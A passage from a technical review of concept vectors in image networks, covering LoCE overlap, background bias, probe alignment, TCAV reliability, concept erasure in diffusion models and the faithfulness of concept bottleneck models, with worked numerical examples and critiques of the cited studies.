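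The double labels would cause overlap in any network. Two nearly identical masks in the same image give nearly identical LoCEs, because the activations are the same and the fitting procedure always starts from zero. The "truck" label is broad, and a network that represents vans much like cars may be representing the vehicles accurately even though it doesn't match the label. Mikriukov and colleagues propose correcting the double labels and splitting "truck" into its three kinds. Repeating the measurements after each change would show how much overlap remains.

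### Close pairs, sample sizes and backgrounds

A single bad label can determine a concept's separation, because the numerator depends on one pair of vectors. In the example with six points, if an annotator also labels the truck at 7 as a bus, the smallest distance between the concepts becomes zero and the separation of both falls from 0.75 to 0. One such label would hardly change purity in a large data set. The near-zero scores for trucks may therefore reflect a few duplicates rather than widespread confusion. Using, say, the fifth percentile of the distances instead of the minimum would make the measure much more robust.

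The minimum also tends to shrink as the data set grows, because adding masks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The 500 LoCEs for people form more than a million pairs with those of other concepts, and one close pair is enough to lower the score. This may be why people have lower separation than zebras even though retrieval works very well for people.

Sample size also affects the overlap ratio. Trucks had a high overlap ratio with cars, and buses had a somewhat lower one. Mikriukov and colleagues think this is partly because cars have more masks than any concept except people. Suppose that 400 cars and 100 trucks have exactly the same distribution of LoCEs. A truck's nearest neighbour is then a car in 400 of 499 cases, so the overlap ratio of trucks with cars is about 0.80, while that of cars with trucks is only about 0.20. This difference comes entirely from the counts, and drawing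 the same number of masks for each concept would remove it.

Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because people have more masks than cars and still remained distinct.

LoCEs can also be similar because the objects appear against similar backgrounds. Boats and elephants had low separation in EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3, which Mikriukov and colleagues attributed to watery surroundings. Since LoCEs depend on the background, a boat on a lake and an elephant in a river can have similar vectors even if the network represents the two objects very differently. People and horses, which often appear in the same photographs, were close in three networks. Pasting boats and elephants onto the same varied backgrounds would show how much of the overlap comes from the objects themselves.

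The measures can also give conflicting results. Some clusters mixed capybaras with bears, most of which have brown fur in MS COCO, yet both concepts had a separation of at least 0.35 in every network. Clustering merges neighbouring groups even when there is a gap between them, whereas separation depends only on the size of the gap.

Mikriukov and colleagues say that confusion in latent space might lead to detection errors, but they don't test this. Both detectors were trained on MS COCO and predict its labels, so one could count how often they label a truck as a car and compare this with the overlap between the two concepts. Without this comparison, a safety engineer cannot tell which overlaps are dangerous.

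### Outliers within a concept

Mikriukov and colleagues ranked the LoCEs of each concept by their total distance to the others. The outliers included bad masks, close-ups, and objects in unusual or difficult settings, such as capybara heads with people or other animals behind them, blurred or distorted photographs of cats, and a cat next to a dog on a sofa.

Ranking by total distance works well for finding bad labels, but it assumes that a concept has one centre. Suppose a concept has 50 LoCEs at 0, 50 at 10, and one, from an odd image, at 5. The distances from the odd image's LoCE add up to 500, and those from any other LoCE add up to 505, so the only isolated example gets the lowest total. If 90 LoCEs are at 0 and ten are at 5, all ten look like outliers, although they may be a regular variant of the concept.

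If concepts often split into sub-concepts, as Mikriukov and colleagues argue, this problem will be common. They suggest using density-based methods instead, which would flag the image at 5 because it has no close neighbours. They leave open whether the network makes more mistakes on the outliers.

### Street scenes without labels

In the street-scene study of networks that learned from unlabelled images, Paulke and colleagues also found overlap, mainly between cars and people. It appeared in two networks, one trained to match altered copies of an image and the other to locate patches. They attribute it partly to cars and people appearing together. All five concepts were separate in the network trained to remove noise, so street scenes don't always produce this overlap.

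Their measure of separation uses average distances, so a single mislabelled mask has little effect, unlike with a minimum.

None of the networks showed distinct sub-concepts, whereas Mikriukov and colleagues found separate ones for near and distant cars. The difference may be due to the images. A street scene often contains cars at several distances, and one LoCE has to cover all of them. The experiment also used images shrunk to 128 × 256 pixels, in which distant cars are tiny.

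Paulke and colleagues also compared separation with performance. They froze each network and used its features to label every pixel of the scenes.

| Training task | Distance between concepts ÷ distance within | Mean IoU on the labelling task |
|---|---|---|
| Locate image patches | 2.88 | 0.35 |
| Match altered copies | 2.95 | 0.42 |
| Remove noise | 5.35 | 0.46 |

They describe this as a strong correlation. The networks rank in the same order on separation and IoU, but with only three networks this would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the differences also don't match. The first two networks have almost the same separation but differ by 0.07 in IoU, while the third has much greater separation than the second but an IoU only 0.04 higher. An untrained starting point gave worse results than all three, as one would expect from training in general. The result justifies repeating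 the comparison with many more networks.

### Overlap among single tokens

LoCEs are classifier weights, so overlap between them is only indirect evidence about where activations lie. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined the activations directly in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector, such as the weights of a linear probe. They compared the scores of tokens labelled as part of the concept with those of tokens from images or texts that do not contain it.

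The scores of in-concept and out-of-concept tokens overlap heavily. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled surfaces, Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold that only 2% of out-of-concept tokens exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of in-concept tokens exceeded it on average.

If 50 of 1,000 tokens show the concept, the threshold would mark 20 of them and 19 of the other 950. Almost half of the marked tokens would not show the concept, and the segmentation's IoU would be 20/69, or 0.29. A lower threshold would mark more of the concept tokens but also more of the background.

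Specific concepts can also overlap. When Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes both images and text, was given a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's tokens scored fairly high for both "person" and "animal".

The highest scores are much more reliable. Most OpenSurfaces images that contain a concept have at least one token above the threshold, so the top token can show whether the concept is present even when the full set of scores cannot locate it. Goldberg and colleagues tested this on whole images using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. On MS COCO, the top token gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. Most concepts were easiest to detect when only the top 5% to 10% of in-concept scores passed the threshold, but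 features from sparse autoencoders gave similar results over a wide range of thresholds.

Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information. They analyse an attention head that both reads and writes along the concept vector. In simplified form, token i's score changes from sᵢ to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and add up to 1 for each token i. High-scoring tokens thus attend more to other high-scoring tokens. Take ten tokens, of which eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 3, and set λ = 1 and γ = 0.2. After one step, the scores are 0.40, 1.61 and 4.26. The gap between the lower two values has grown by 21% and the gap between the upper two by 33%. Repeating the step eventually evens out the relative differences among the high scores, but real networks have a limited number of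 layers and the tail can stand out before this happens. The theory doesn't explain why some tokens start with higher scores.

These experiments measure overlap along one direction. Two groups of tokens can have the same scores on a vector and still be far apart in other directions, so a curved region might separate them. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a single vector as a full description of a concept than against concept regions. Some of the overlap may come from the labels, which mark every token in the outline of a car as "car", even one that shows a reflection in the window.

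Goldberg and colleagues also averaged the top-scoring tokens of each image to get a vector for that image, and used it in place of the global vector as the target for attribution maps, a kind of saliency map. With Llama's linear probes on MS COCO, these maps matched human-drawn outlines at least as well as maps made with the global vector, for all nine attribution methods tested. This supports the case for fitting concepts to individual images, and the method needs no mask for an image once the concept vector and threshold exist.

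### Removing one concept damages another

Overlap matters in practice when someone wants to remove a concept from a model. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate images from text by gradually removing noise. Developers may want such a model to stop producing a certain object while leaving everything else intact.

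Wang and colleagues define a concept's region as the set of activations produced by prompts whose images show the concept, taken at one layer and one generation step. Their overlap coefficient κ is the share of a target concept's region that other concepts' regions also cover, after every region is widened by a fixed radius. They estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept, counting a target activation as covered if it is as close to some activation of a neighbouring concept as two target activations typically are to each other. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, κ was 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

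They then derive a lower bound on the damage to other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the removal. The damage γ is the average distance that the activations for other concepts move. L limits how quickly the probability of generating a concept can change as the activations move.

If a prompt used to produce a horse every time and may now do so with probability at most ε, its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L, where L is the most the probability can change per unit of movement. If other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region, their activations should move as well. With κ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.01, horse activations have to move by at least 90 units and those of other concepts by at least 72 on average.

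Going from horses to other concepts requires another assumption. The coefficient κ is a share of the horse region, while γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts, including castles. Only seven of the 64 other concepts are neighbours of horses, so even if all the prompts for those seven fell inside the horse region, they would make up 11% of the prompts in the average, far below 81%. The bound is therefore more plausible for close neighbours than for other concepts in general.

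The experiments support a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving its neighbours. Wang and colleagues applied 13 removal methods to the five target concepts and checked the edited models' images with a separate classifier. Erasure is the percentage of images from prompts naming the target that no longer show it. Preservation is the accuracy on neighbouring concepts, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100. No method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on preservation. STEREO, which trains against attempts to bring the concept back, scored 99.8 on erasure and 18.0 on preservation. UCE, which edits the weights with a direct formula, scored 80.6 on erasure and 88.6 on preservation.

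With STEREO, preservation fell with each increase in κ, from 32 for castles to 2 for dogs, but it fell unevenly. Cats have almost three times the overlap of castles, yet their preservation score was only four points lower, at 28. Concepts near castles were badly damaged despite the low overlap, so an aggressive method can cause much of the damage by itself. For five further targets, κ and preservation were negatively correlated with all four methods tested, though Wang and colleagues note that none of these correlations is individually statistically significant.

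κ also depends on where one measures it. For castles, it was 0.27 halfway through generation but 0.77 at an earlier step, and it was 0.72 in a newer model, SDXL. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of concepts, which was more stable across layers and steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4. A percentage of overlap between two concepts means little without the layer, step and radius.

Many of the neighbours are also kinds of the target. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "mare" and "foal". For horses, "mare" alone gives a κ of 0.78, and adding all the other neighbours raises it only to 0.81. A mare is a horse, so the two regions should overlap even in a network that represents both perfectly. Anyone who wants a model to stop drawing horses presumably wants it to stop drawing mares, yet the preservation score counts the loss of mares as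 damage. Donkeys are a better test because they are not horses. In one example, STEREO ruined the images of donkeys as well, while a weaker method preserved the donkeys but still produced horses when the prompt mentioned a jockey. Scoring donkeys and mares separately would show how much of the measured trade-off is due to confusion between different animals.

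## What a concept vector picks up besides the concept

Boats and elephants had similar LoCEs in three networks, probably because both often appear near water. A vector trained on many images of a concept can likewise encode the concept's usual surroundings. It may still predict the annotators' masks well on ordinary photographs, even though it doesn't represent the concept alone.

A concept detector can pick up other features even when its training labels are correct. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector trained on labels for "wings" may use the blue as evidence. Checking whether it does requires images that contain only one of the two.

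### Putting the same object on new backgrounds

Schwalbe and colleagues made such images by cutting objects out along their masks and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a set of ImageNet photographs with object masks. They tested the six networks from the LoCE experiments and VGG16, an older convolutional classifier.

Some of the new backgrounds were photographs from Places205, a collection of scenes in 205 categories. Others were Voronoi patchworks, which divide the image into eight irregular cells and fill each with a piece of a scene. A text-to-image model generated the rest, which showed jungles, deserts, oceans and similar scenes. The pasted images look odd as a whole, but this matters less for segmentation, because the probe classifies one position at a time.

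To look for bias, Schwalbe and colleagues trained vectors on ordinary photographs and tested them on objects pasted onto ten groups of Places205 scenes. The table gives the percentage difference between the IoU on each group and the IoU on random scenes, for global vectors in late layers, averaged over the seven networks.

| Concept | Field | Forest | Indoors | Machinery | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
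| Red fox | +3.5 | +4.1 | −10.0 | −15.4 | −0.9 |
| African elephant | +5.5 | +3.5 | −12.6 | −15.8 | −2.2 |
| Cat | −1.9 | −1.7 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Train | +14.8 | +3.7 | −22.8 | −32.5 | −4.9 |
| Street sign | +9.5 | +6.6 | −12.9 | −19.7 | −9.7 |
| Person | +1.1 | +1.3 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −2.3 |

Engine-room backgrounds lowered the IoU for almost every concept, possibly just because cluttered scenes are hard to segment. But indoor backgrounds raised the IoU for cats and lowered it for foxes, so the difficulty of the scenes cannot fully explain the effect of the background.

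### Animals on roads

Road scenes lowered the IoU of the global vectors for 15 of the 20 PASCAL VOC concepts and 40 of the 50 ImageNetS50 concepts, but mostly by small amounts. Schwalbe and colleagues, whose main worry is animals on roads, call these results alarming, although the losses were smallest for the animals that a driver might meet. The IoU fell by 0.9% for foxes and rose slightly for cows, sheep and wild boar. The largest losses, around 10% each, were for boats, street signs, boathouses and ladybirds.

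Each figure for an ImageNetS50 concept comes from only ten test photographs of that concept, so a change of 1% could easily be due to chance. The fox vector's IoU was about 8% lower on roads than on the original photographs, but it was nearly as low on random scenes. The study is good evidence that concept vectors depend on backgrounds, but much weaker evidence that roads are a particular problem for animal concepts.

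Some of the losses may come from label errors. For example, a photograph of a road may contain a real street sign, which the mask of the pasted sign does not cover. Schwalbe and colleagues removed backgrounds for which a vision transformer's top five predictions included the concept, and they think the remaining label errors cannot fully explain the losses for signs and trains.

### Relying on grass or rejecting it

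Schwalbe and colleagues suspect that the fox vector does better in fields because it uses the vegetation as evidence for a fox. But a segmentation probe scores every position, so a probe that did this would tend to label the vegetation as fox too.

The probe may instead have learned to reject only the backgrounds it saw in training. Suppose a fox covers 20 of the 100 positions in an image of a meadow, and the probe marks everything that isn't green, so its IoU is 1. If we move the fox to a grey road, the probe marks all 100 positions and its IoU falls to 0.2, although it never used grass as evidence for the fox.

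Both explanations could be partly right, because the activation pixels inside the fox also contain some information about its surroundings. One could distinguish them by checking the scores when the fox is on a road. The fox's own pixels should score lower if the probe relies on vegetation, and the road's pixels should score too high if the probe has only learned to reject vegetation.

### Bias in the examples or in the network

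A bias found in testing may come from the photographs used to train the vector or from the network's own activations. To find out which, Schwalbe and colleagues trained new vectors on objects with random backgrounds. If the bias disappears, the activations contained enough information for a linear probe, and the bias came from the original photographs. If it remains, the network may represent the concept differently on different backgrounds, or some scenes may be hard for any linear probe.

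Concept vectors trained on random backgrounds had clearly higher IoU on random backgrounds, with the largest gains in early layers. On unaltered photographs, they did as well as the old vectors or only slightly worse. A good part of the bias therefore came from the photographs. Since the new vectors still worked on unaltered photographs, they probably don't mainly detect the sharp edges of pasted objects.

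Using 4, 8 or 32 new backgrounds per image did not raise the IoU more than using one did. The gains were consistently large for dogs, dining tables and people. The vectors for people had shown only modest differences between backgrounds in the earlier test, so retraining can reveal a bias that testing alone would miss.

The new vectors also pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones, and they differed from each other depending on whether the backgrounds were whole scenes, patchworks or generated images. Randomising the background removes one influence on the vector but does not produce the same direction across methods.

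Sometimes the network itself is biased. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) broke the activations of biased classifiers into components without using concept labels, and reliably found a component dominated by the background. For a class of waterbirds, one component corresponded to the birds and another to the sea. In tests on coloured digits, unbiased networks had no such component.

### Averaged local vectors and their backgrounds

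Schwalbe and colleagues also compared global vectors with GloCEs, the averages of vectors fitted to single images. The GloCEs had a slightly higher IoU at every depth.

| Method | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloCE | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Global vector | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

In the LoCE experiments, the global vector did better in all 17 layers, by 0.16 on average. The later study used different images, with far fewer per concept, and a different loss (weighted cross-entropy). The differences it found between the methods are also small compared with the variation between concepts and networks (standard deviation about 0.25). Neither method seems better in general.

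The GloCEs, however, depended more on the original backgrounds. With the global vector, the IoU for foxes was 8% higher on the original photographs than on random scenes. With the GloCE, it was 21% higher. For cats, the figures were 11% and 32%. Schwalbe and colleagues count this in the GloCE's favour because it makes biases easier to detect, but it is a drawback for someone who wants a vector for the fox itself.

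In their comparison, they also ran an experiment proposed in the LoCE work, fitting vectors to the same object on different backgrounds. The resulting LoCEs were much less similar to each other than the corresponding global vectors were, though averaging removed most of the difference. An object's LoCE can therefore change considerably when only the background changes.

### A probe that never saw the concept

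The same problem affects vectors from whole-image classifiers, such as those in TCAV. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every concept was perfectly separable on the training images, but with only 100 images in a space of about 100,000 dimensions, this is almost no evidence about the concepts. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

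Even 81% on new images doesn't show that a probe has learned its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this by building probes that never saw it:

1. Train an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse".
2. Run it on images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly marks as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses.
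4. Test the second probe on real images with and without horses.

The second probes averaged 74% accuracy, only seven points below the ordinary ones. Their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the ordinary probes' vectors, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlates, features that help predict the concept but are not part of it.

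Part of this result follows from the procedure. The first probe selects the false positives because they score highly on its vector, and the second probe has to find a direction that gives those same images high scores, so the two vectors are bound to be somewhat similar. The false positives may also include donkeys, whose resemblance to horses could add to the similarity. Sorting the false positives by what they show would give a better estimate of how much is due to pasture and how much to horse-like animals.

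They also subtracted from the original vector the part it shares with the second. With a cosine of 0.62 between the two vectors, this removes 38% of the original's squared length. For "car", images generated to match the original vector showed vegetation and stretches of road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction. If some false positives resemble the concept, though, the subtraction also removes part of the concept.

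### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the term concept alignment for how well a vector captures the intended concept, and they propose three kinds of measure.

Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. A probe that recognizes horses by the pasture around them should score poorly on this measure.

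The segmentation score measures how much of a linear probe's evidence for a concept comes from the part of the image that shows it. The probe's score is a sum of contributions from each position, with the constant term spread evenly across positions. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the concept's mask. For a car probe, if the car contributes 2, the road 3 and the sky −1, the segmentation score is 2/5, or 0.4. If the evidence were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the share of the image that the car covers, which is the natural baseline.

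Augmentation robustness measures how little the vector responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If a change moves the activations by Δz and the vector v has length 1, then

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A robustness score of 1 means that the changes are perpendicular to the vector. In about 100,000 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997. That is higher than any of the probes with a separate weight for each position, which scored between 0.91 and 0.996. High robustness is therefore useful only in a vector that also detects the concept.

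The table compares four ways of finding the vector. In each cell, the first number is for probes with a separate weight for every channel at every position, and the second is for probes with one weight per channel.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Difference of averages | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
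| Trained on masks | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Average of classifier and mask vectors | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.21 |

The probes rank very differently on ordinary accuracy and hard accuracy. Those trained on masks did worst on ordinary images and best on images with changed backgrounds. Using one weight per channel helped in nearly every case. A probe with one weight per channel cannot learn that a feature matters only in one part of the image. Several ordinary classifiers for "building" relied on an upper corner of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

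No probe did well on hard accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. The threshold may explain some of the lost accuracy. If pasting an object onto a strange background lowers the probe's score for every image, all the horse images may fall below a threshold set on ordinary photographs, even if they still score higher than images without horses. Measuring how often an image with the concept outscores one without it would avoid this problem.

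### A good detector and a good direction

Features unrelated to the concept can also make a vector wrong. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) distinguish a filter, the vector of weights that best detects a concept, from a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

Suppose that stripes add 1 to only the first of two channels, and brightness adds 2 or −2 to both.

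| Image | Activations | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Striped, dark | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| Plain, bright | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Plain, dark | (−2, −2) | 0 | −2 |

The filter (1, −1) detects stripes perfectly, because subtracting the second channel removes the brightness from the first. But adding stripes to an image moves its activations along (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the filter. The filter's negative weight on the second channel does not mean that stripes reduce that channel's activation. The direction (1, 0) matches the effect of adding stripes but detects them poorly, since no threshold on it classifies more than three of the four images correctly.

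Pahde and colleagues find the pattern by predicting the activations from the label instead of the label from the activations. With two labels, this gives the difference between the average activations for each label, which is the same direction that FastCAV computes. In the example, the striped images average (1, 0) and the plain ones average (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0), the correct direction.

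The test used images where the concept could be added or removed, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin. The resulting change in activations gives the true direction for each image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three data sets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

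A more accurate direction can matter when developers use it to change a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG16 to stop relying on timestamps they had added to some melanoma photographs. The share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern vector, but only to 0.54 with the best filter vector. In two other networks, the two kinds of vector gave shares within 0.03 of each other.

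Averaging removes brightness only if bright images are equally common among striped and plain images. If three quarters of the striped images are bright but only a quarter of the plain ones, the averages become (2, 1) and (−1, −1). Their difference is (3, 2), which mixes stripes with brightness. The filter (1, −1) still detects stripes perfectly. Patterns therefore leave out unrelated variation but include anything that regularly occurs with the concept.

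In a comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, concept vectors computed as differences of averages had the lowest hard accuracy of the methods tested, and more training images did not improve it. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to include it.

### What the vector is compared with

A concept vector describes how images with the concept differ from images without it, so it depends on both sets. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector as a random quantity and derive its distribution. For the difference of averages, the expected vector and its covariance are

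E[v] = μ₁ − μ₀  and  Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the activations for the n₁ images with the concept, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are those for the n₀ images without it. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong.

Collecting more images reduces the covariance of the concept vector but does not change its expected value. Suppose one channel responds to horses and another to grass, and horse photographs average (3, 3). If the other photographs show city streets and average (0, 0), the vector is (3, 3), with equal horse and grass components. If they show empty pastures and average (0, 3), the vector is (3, 0). This difference comes from the choice of comparison photographs rather than sampling error, so adding more street photographs would not remove the grass component from the first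 vector.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined a network that classifies melanoma and found that changing the negative examples substantially changed what the concept vectors meant. Some of the medical concepts were also entangled, meaning that the vector for one gave higher scores to images with another. A measured effect of the first concept then includes an unknown contribution from the second.

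The dependence on negative examples also allows manipulation. TCAV users often choose these examples rather arbitrarily, so someone could choose the set that makes a network look least biased. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated a worst case on a small image classifier by adjusting a concept vector until the concept's measured influence had the direction they wanted. They worked directly in latent space. Someone limited to selecting real photographs would have less freedom, but readers would not notice the selection unless the report named the negative set and gave results for other sets.

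### Vectors that change between runs

Even with a fixed source of negative examples, the vector varies with the random images drawn from it. Drawing more images reduces this variation, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variation in TCAV scores often doesn't shrink in the same way. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a tiny change in the vector can change the score by flipping the sign of an image's sensitivity that is close to zero, however many random images are used.

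Given a fixed supply of random images, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using as many as possible in a single difference of averages if the goal is a stable vector. If the goal is a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the images into several sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) combine a concept vector's stability and accuracy in one measure. They train the vector several times, then multiply the average F1 score for telling the concept from other concepts by the average cosine between vectors from different runs. The accurate ResNet-50 vectors described earlier, which had an average cosine of 0.19, could score at most 0.19.

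Aggregating activations to reduce the number of dimensions can make concept vectors more stable. Using one weight per channel has a similar effect, and it also improved alignment in *Probing the Probes*. With fewer weights, there are fewer ways to separate the same images.

A vector can be stable across runs without matching its concept, for example if it includes grass every time. A stable vector may also not describe the whole network, because vectors for the same concept can have different effects in different layers, as Nicolson and colleagues found. They also showed that a vector can represent "stripes on the right" instead of stripes in general if most of the examples show stripes there.

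### Checking a vector

Testing a fox probe on held-out images shows whether it has merely memorised its training set. If those images come from the same source as the training set, however, the test cannot reveal whether the probe has picked up a correlate such as vegetation, because the foxes in them will be standing on grass too.

Controls with random concepts show how high scores can get by chance, but they also can't distinguish a vector that detects the concept from one that detects something correlated with it. Photographs of foxes contain more vegetation than random photographs, so a vector for foxes that detected only vegetation would pass this test.

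Changing the backgrounds does show that the vector responds to vegetation. Schwalbe and colleagues found that one new background per image and one late layer were enough to get useful results, so the test takes little work once the masks exist. However, it only detects correlates outside the object. A "car" vector that responds only to wheels would pass, because the wheels stay in the image when the background changes. Covering the wheels or testing on motorbikes would reveal the error.

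Where there are no masks, training a separate fox vector against each of several sets of negative examples can help. One set might contain random photographs, another meadows without foxes, and a third dogs and other animals with similar fur. If the resulting vectors point in very different directions, the differences show which features the fox vector contains besides the fox. Nicolson and colleagues also recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts, which would show, for example, whether "fox" is closer to "grass" than to "dog".

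## Whether the network uses what the explanation shows

In DETR, LoCEs fitted capybaras better than familiar objects, even though the training data contained no capybaras. The features used to produce the capybara masks may help DETR detect bears, or they may have no effect on its output. The masks would look the same in either case, because the difference is in how the later layers use those features.

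Suppose a layer has two channels, one for cars and one for shadows, and the later layers compute a "brake" score of 3a₁, where a₁ is the car channel's activation. A probe with weights (0, 1) could segment every shadow perfectly, but setting the shadow channel to zero would not change the brake score.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing the activations or calculating the effect of changing them. The usual tests do this with a concept vector or a list of concept scores, so they rely on that representation's assumptions about the concept's shape.

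### Derivatives along a concept vector

TCAV calculates how fast a class score changes as the activations move along a concept vector. This assumes that the same direction represents the concept in every image.

Suppose near cars add 1 to the first channel, a₁, distant cars add 1 to the second, a₂, and the brake score is a₁ − a₂. A car vector trained on equal numbers of near and distant cars points along (1, 1). The derivative of the score in that direction is 1 − 1 = 0 for every image, so cars seem to have no effect, even though the score depends only on them. Separate vectors for near and distant cars would give derivatives of 1 and −1.

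Kim and colleagues also train vectors to separate related concepts, such as striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. A user could train a vector to separate near cars from distant ones, but only after discovering that the network distinguishes them. If a concept's region is curved, the direction towards its boundary changes from point to point, so the test would need a different direction for each image.

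A derivative also describes only the effect of very small changes. If a zebra score rises with the activation for stripes but levels off at 1, its derivative is zero for an image with a stripe activation of 2. Removing the stripes would still reduce the score from 1 to 0.

The best evidence that TCAV can test whether a network uses a concept is the earlier experiment with captioned photographs. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even when the training captions were always correct. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable. The TCAV scores showed the same patterns for both classes.

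A medical example in the same work is less conclusive. The network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Its score for grade 1 was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often graded grade 1 cases as grade 2. Kim and colleagues connect the two findings, but a positive sensitivity means that the aneurysms raise the grade 1 score, which by itself would make this error less likely. We would also need to know whether they raise the grade 2 score by more.

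### Removing a direction

A larger intervention removes everything that lies along the concept vector. If v has length 1, the activation a becomes

a′ = a − (a · v)v

The researcher then runs the later layers on a′ and compares the outputs. This would reveal the effect of stripes in the zebra example, where the derivative is zero. But it assumes that v contains all the information about the concept.

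In the earlier example with near cars, distant cars and background, the network doesn't use what the explanation shows. The vector v points along (1, 1), the average of the two kinds of car.

| Activation pixel | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Near car | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Distant car | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Background | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The three points are exactly as far apart as before. If the later layers detect a car by whether the two channels differ by more than 1, their output doesn't change. A researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use information about cars, even though the removal left that information in place.

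Removing a concept vector can also change the output when the network doesn't use the concept. If a vector for "boat" also contains water, removing it may lower the boat score because the network has lost the water. The edited activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, so removing any direction could change the output. Removing random directions and directions for unrelated concepts would show how large these effects are.

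### Replacing activations with concept scores

A third approach, used in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, keeps the early part of a trained network, calculates a score for each concept from its activations, and trains a new classifier to predict the class from these scores alone. High accuracy may not show that the concepts capture the information about the class in the network's activations.

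Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by replacing concept vectors with random ones. They drew every weight from a normal distribution, scaled each vector to length 1, and trained only the final classifier. They ran the tests on CUB (bird photographs), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), and Elements (synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes).

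On all four data sets, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random scores increased. Models with real concepts were only slightly better than models with the same number of random scores.

Random scores work because they can preserve the information in the activations. Suppose a layer has two channels, and we calculate two arbitrary scores:

s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂  and  s₂ = a₁ − a₂

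We could label s₁ and s₂ "has wings" and "has a beak", but a classifier can still recover a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/3 and a₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/3, which gives it all the information the original classifier had.

Larger layers do not need one score per channel. If all activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random scores are almost always enough to reconstruct them exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to curved surfaces, where the number of scores needed to approximately preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of channels. This result assumes that activations lie close to such a surface. In the experiments, a linear decoder reconstructed the activations better as the number of random scores increased.

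### Checking the concepts behind the scores

Elements allows a stricter test because the true concepts are known. Each image contains one object, whose shape, colour and texture determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that calculates the class from the concept scores, assuming each score measures the concept it is labelled with. They also measured the cosine between each concept vector and a reference vector fitted to correctly labelled images from the task.

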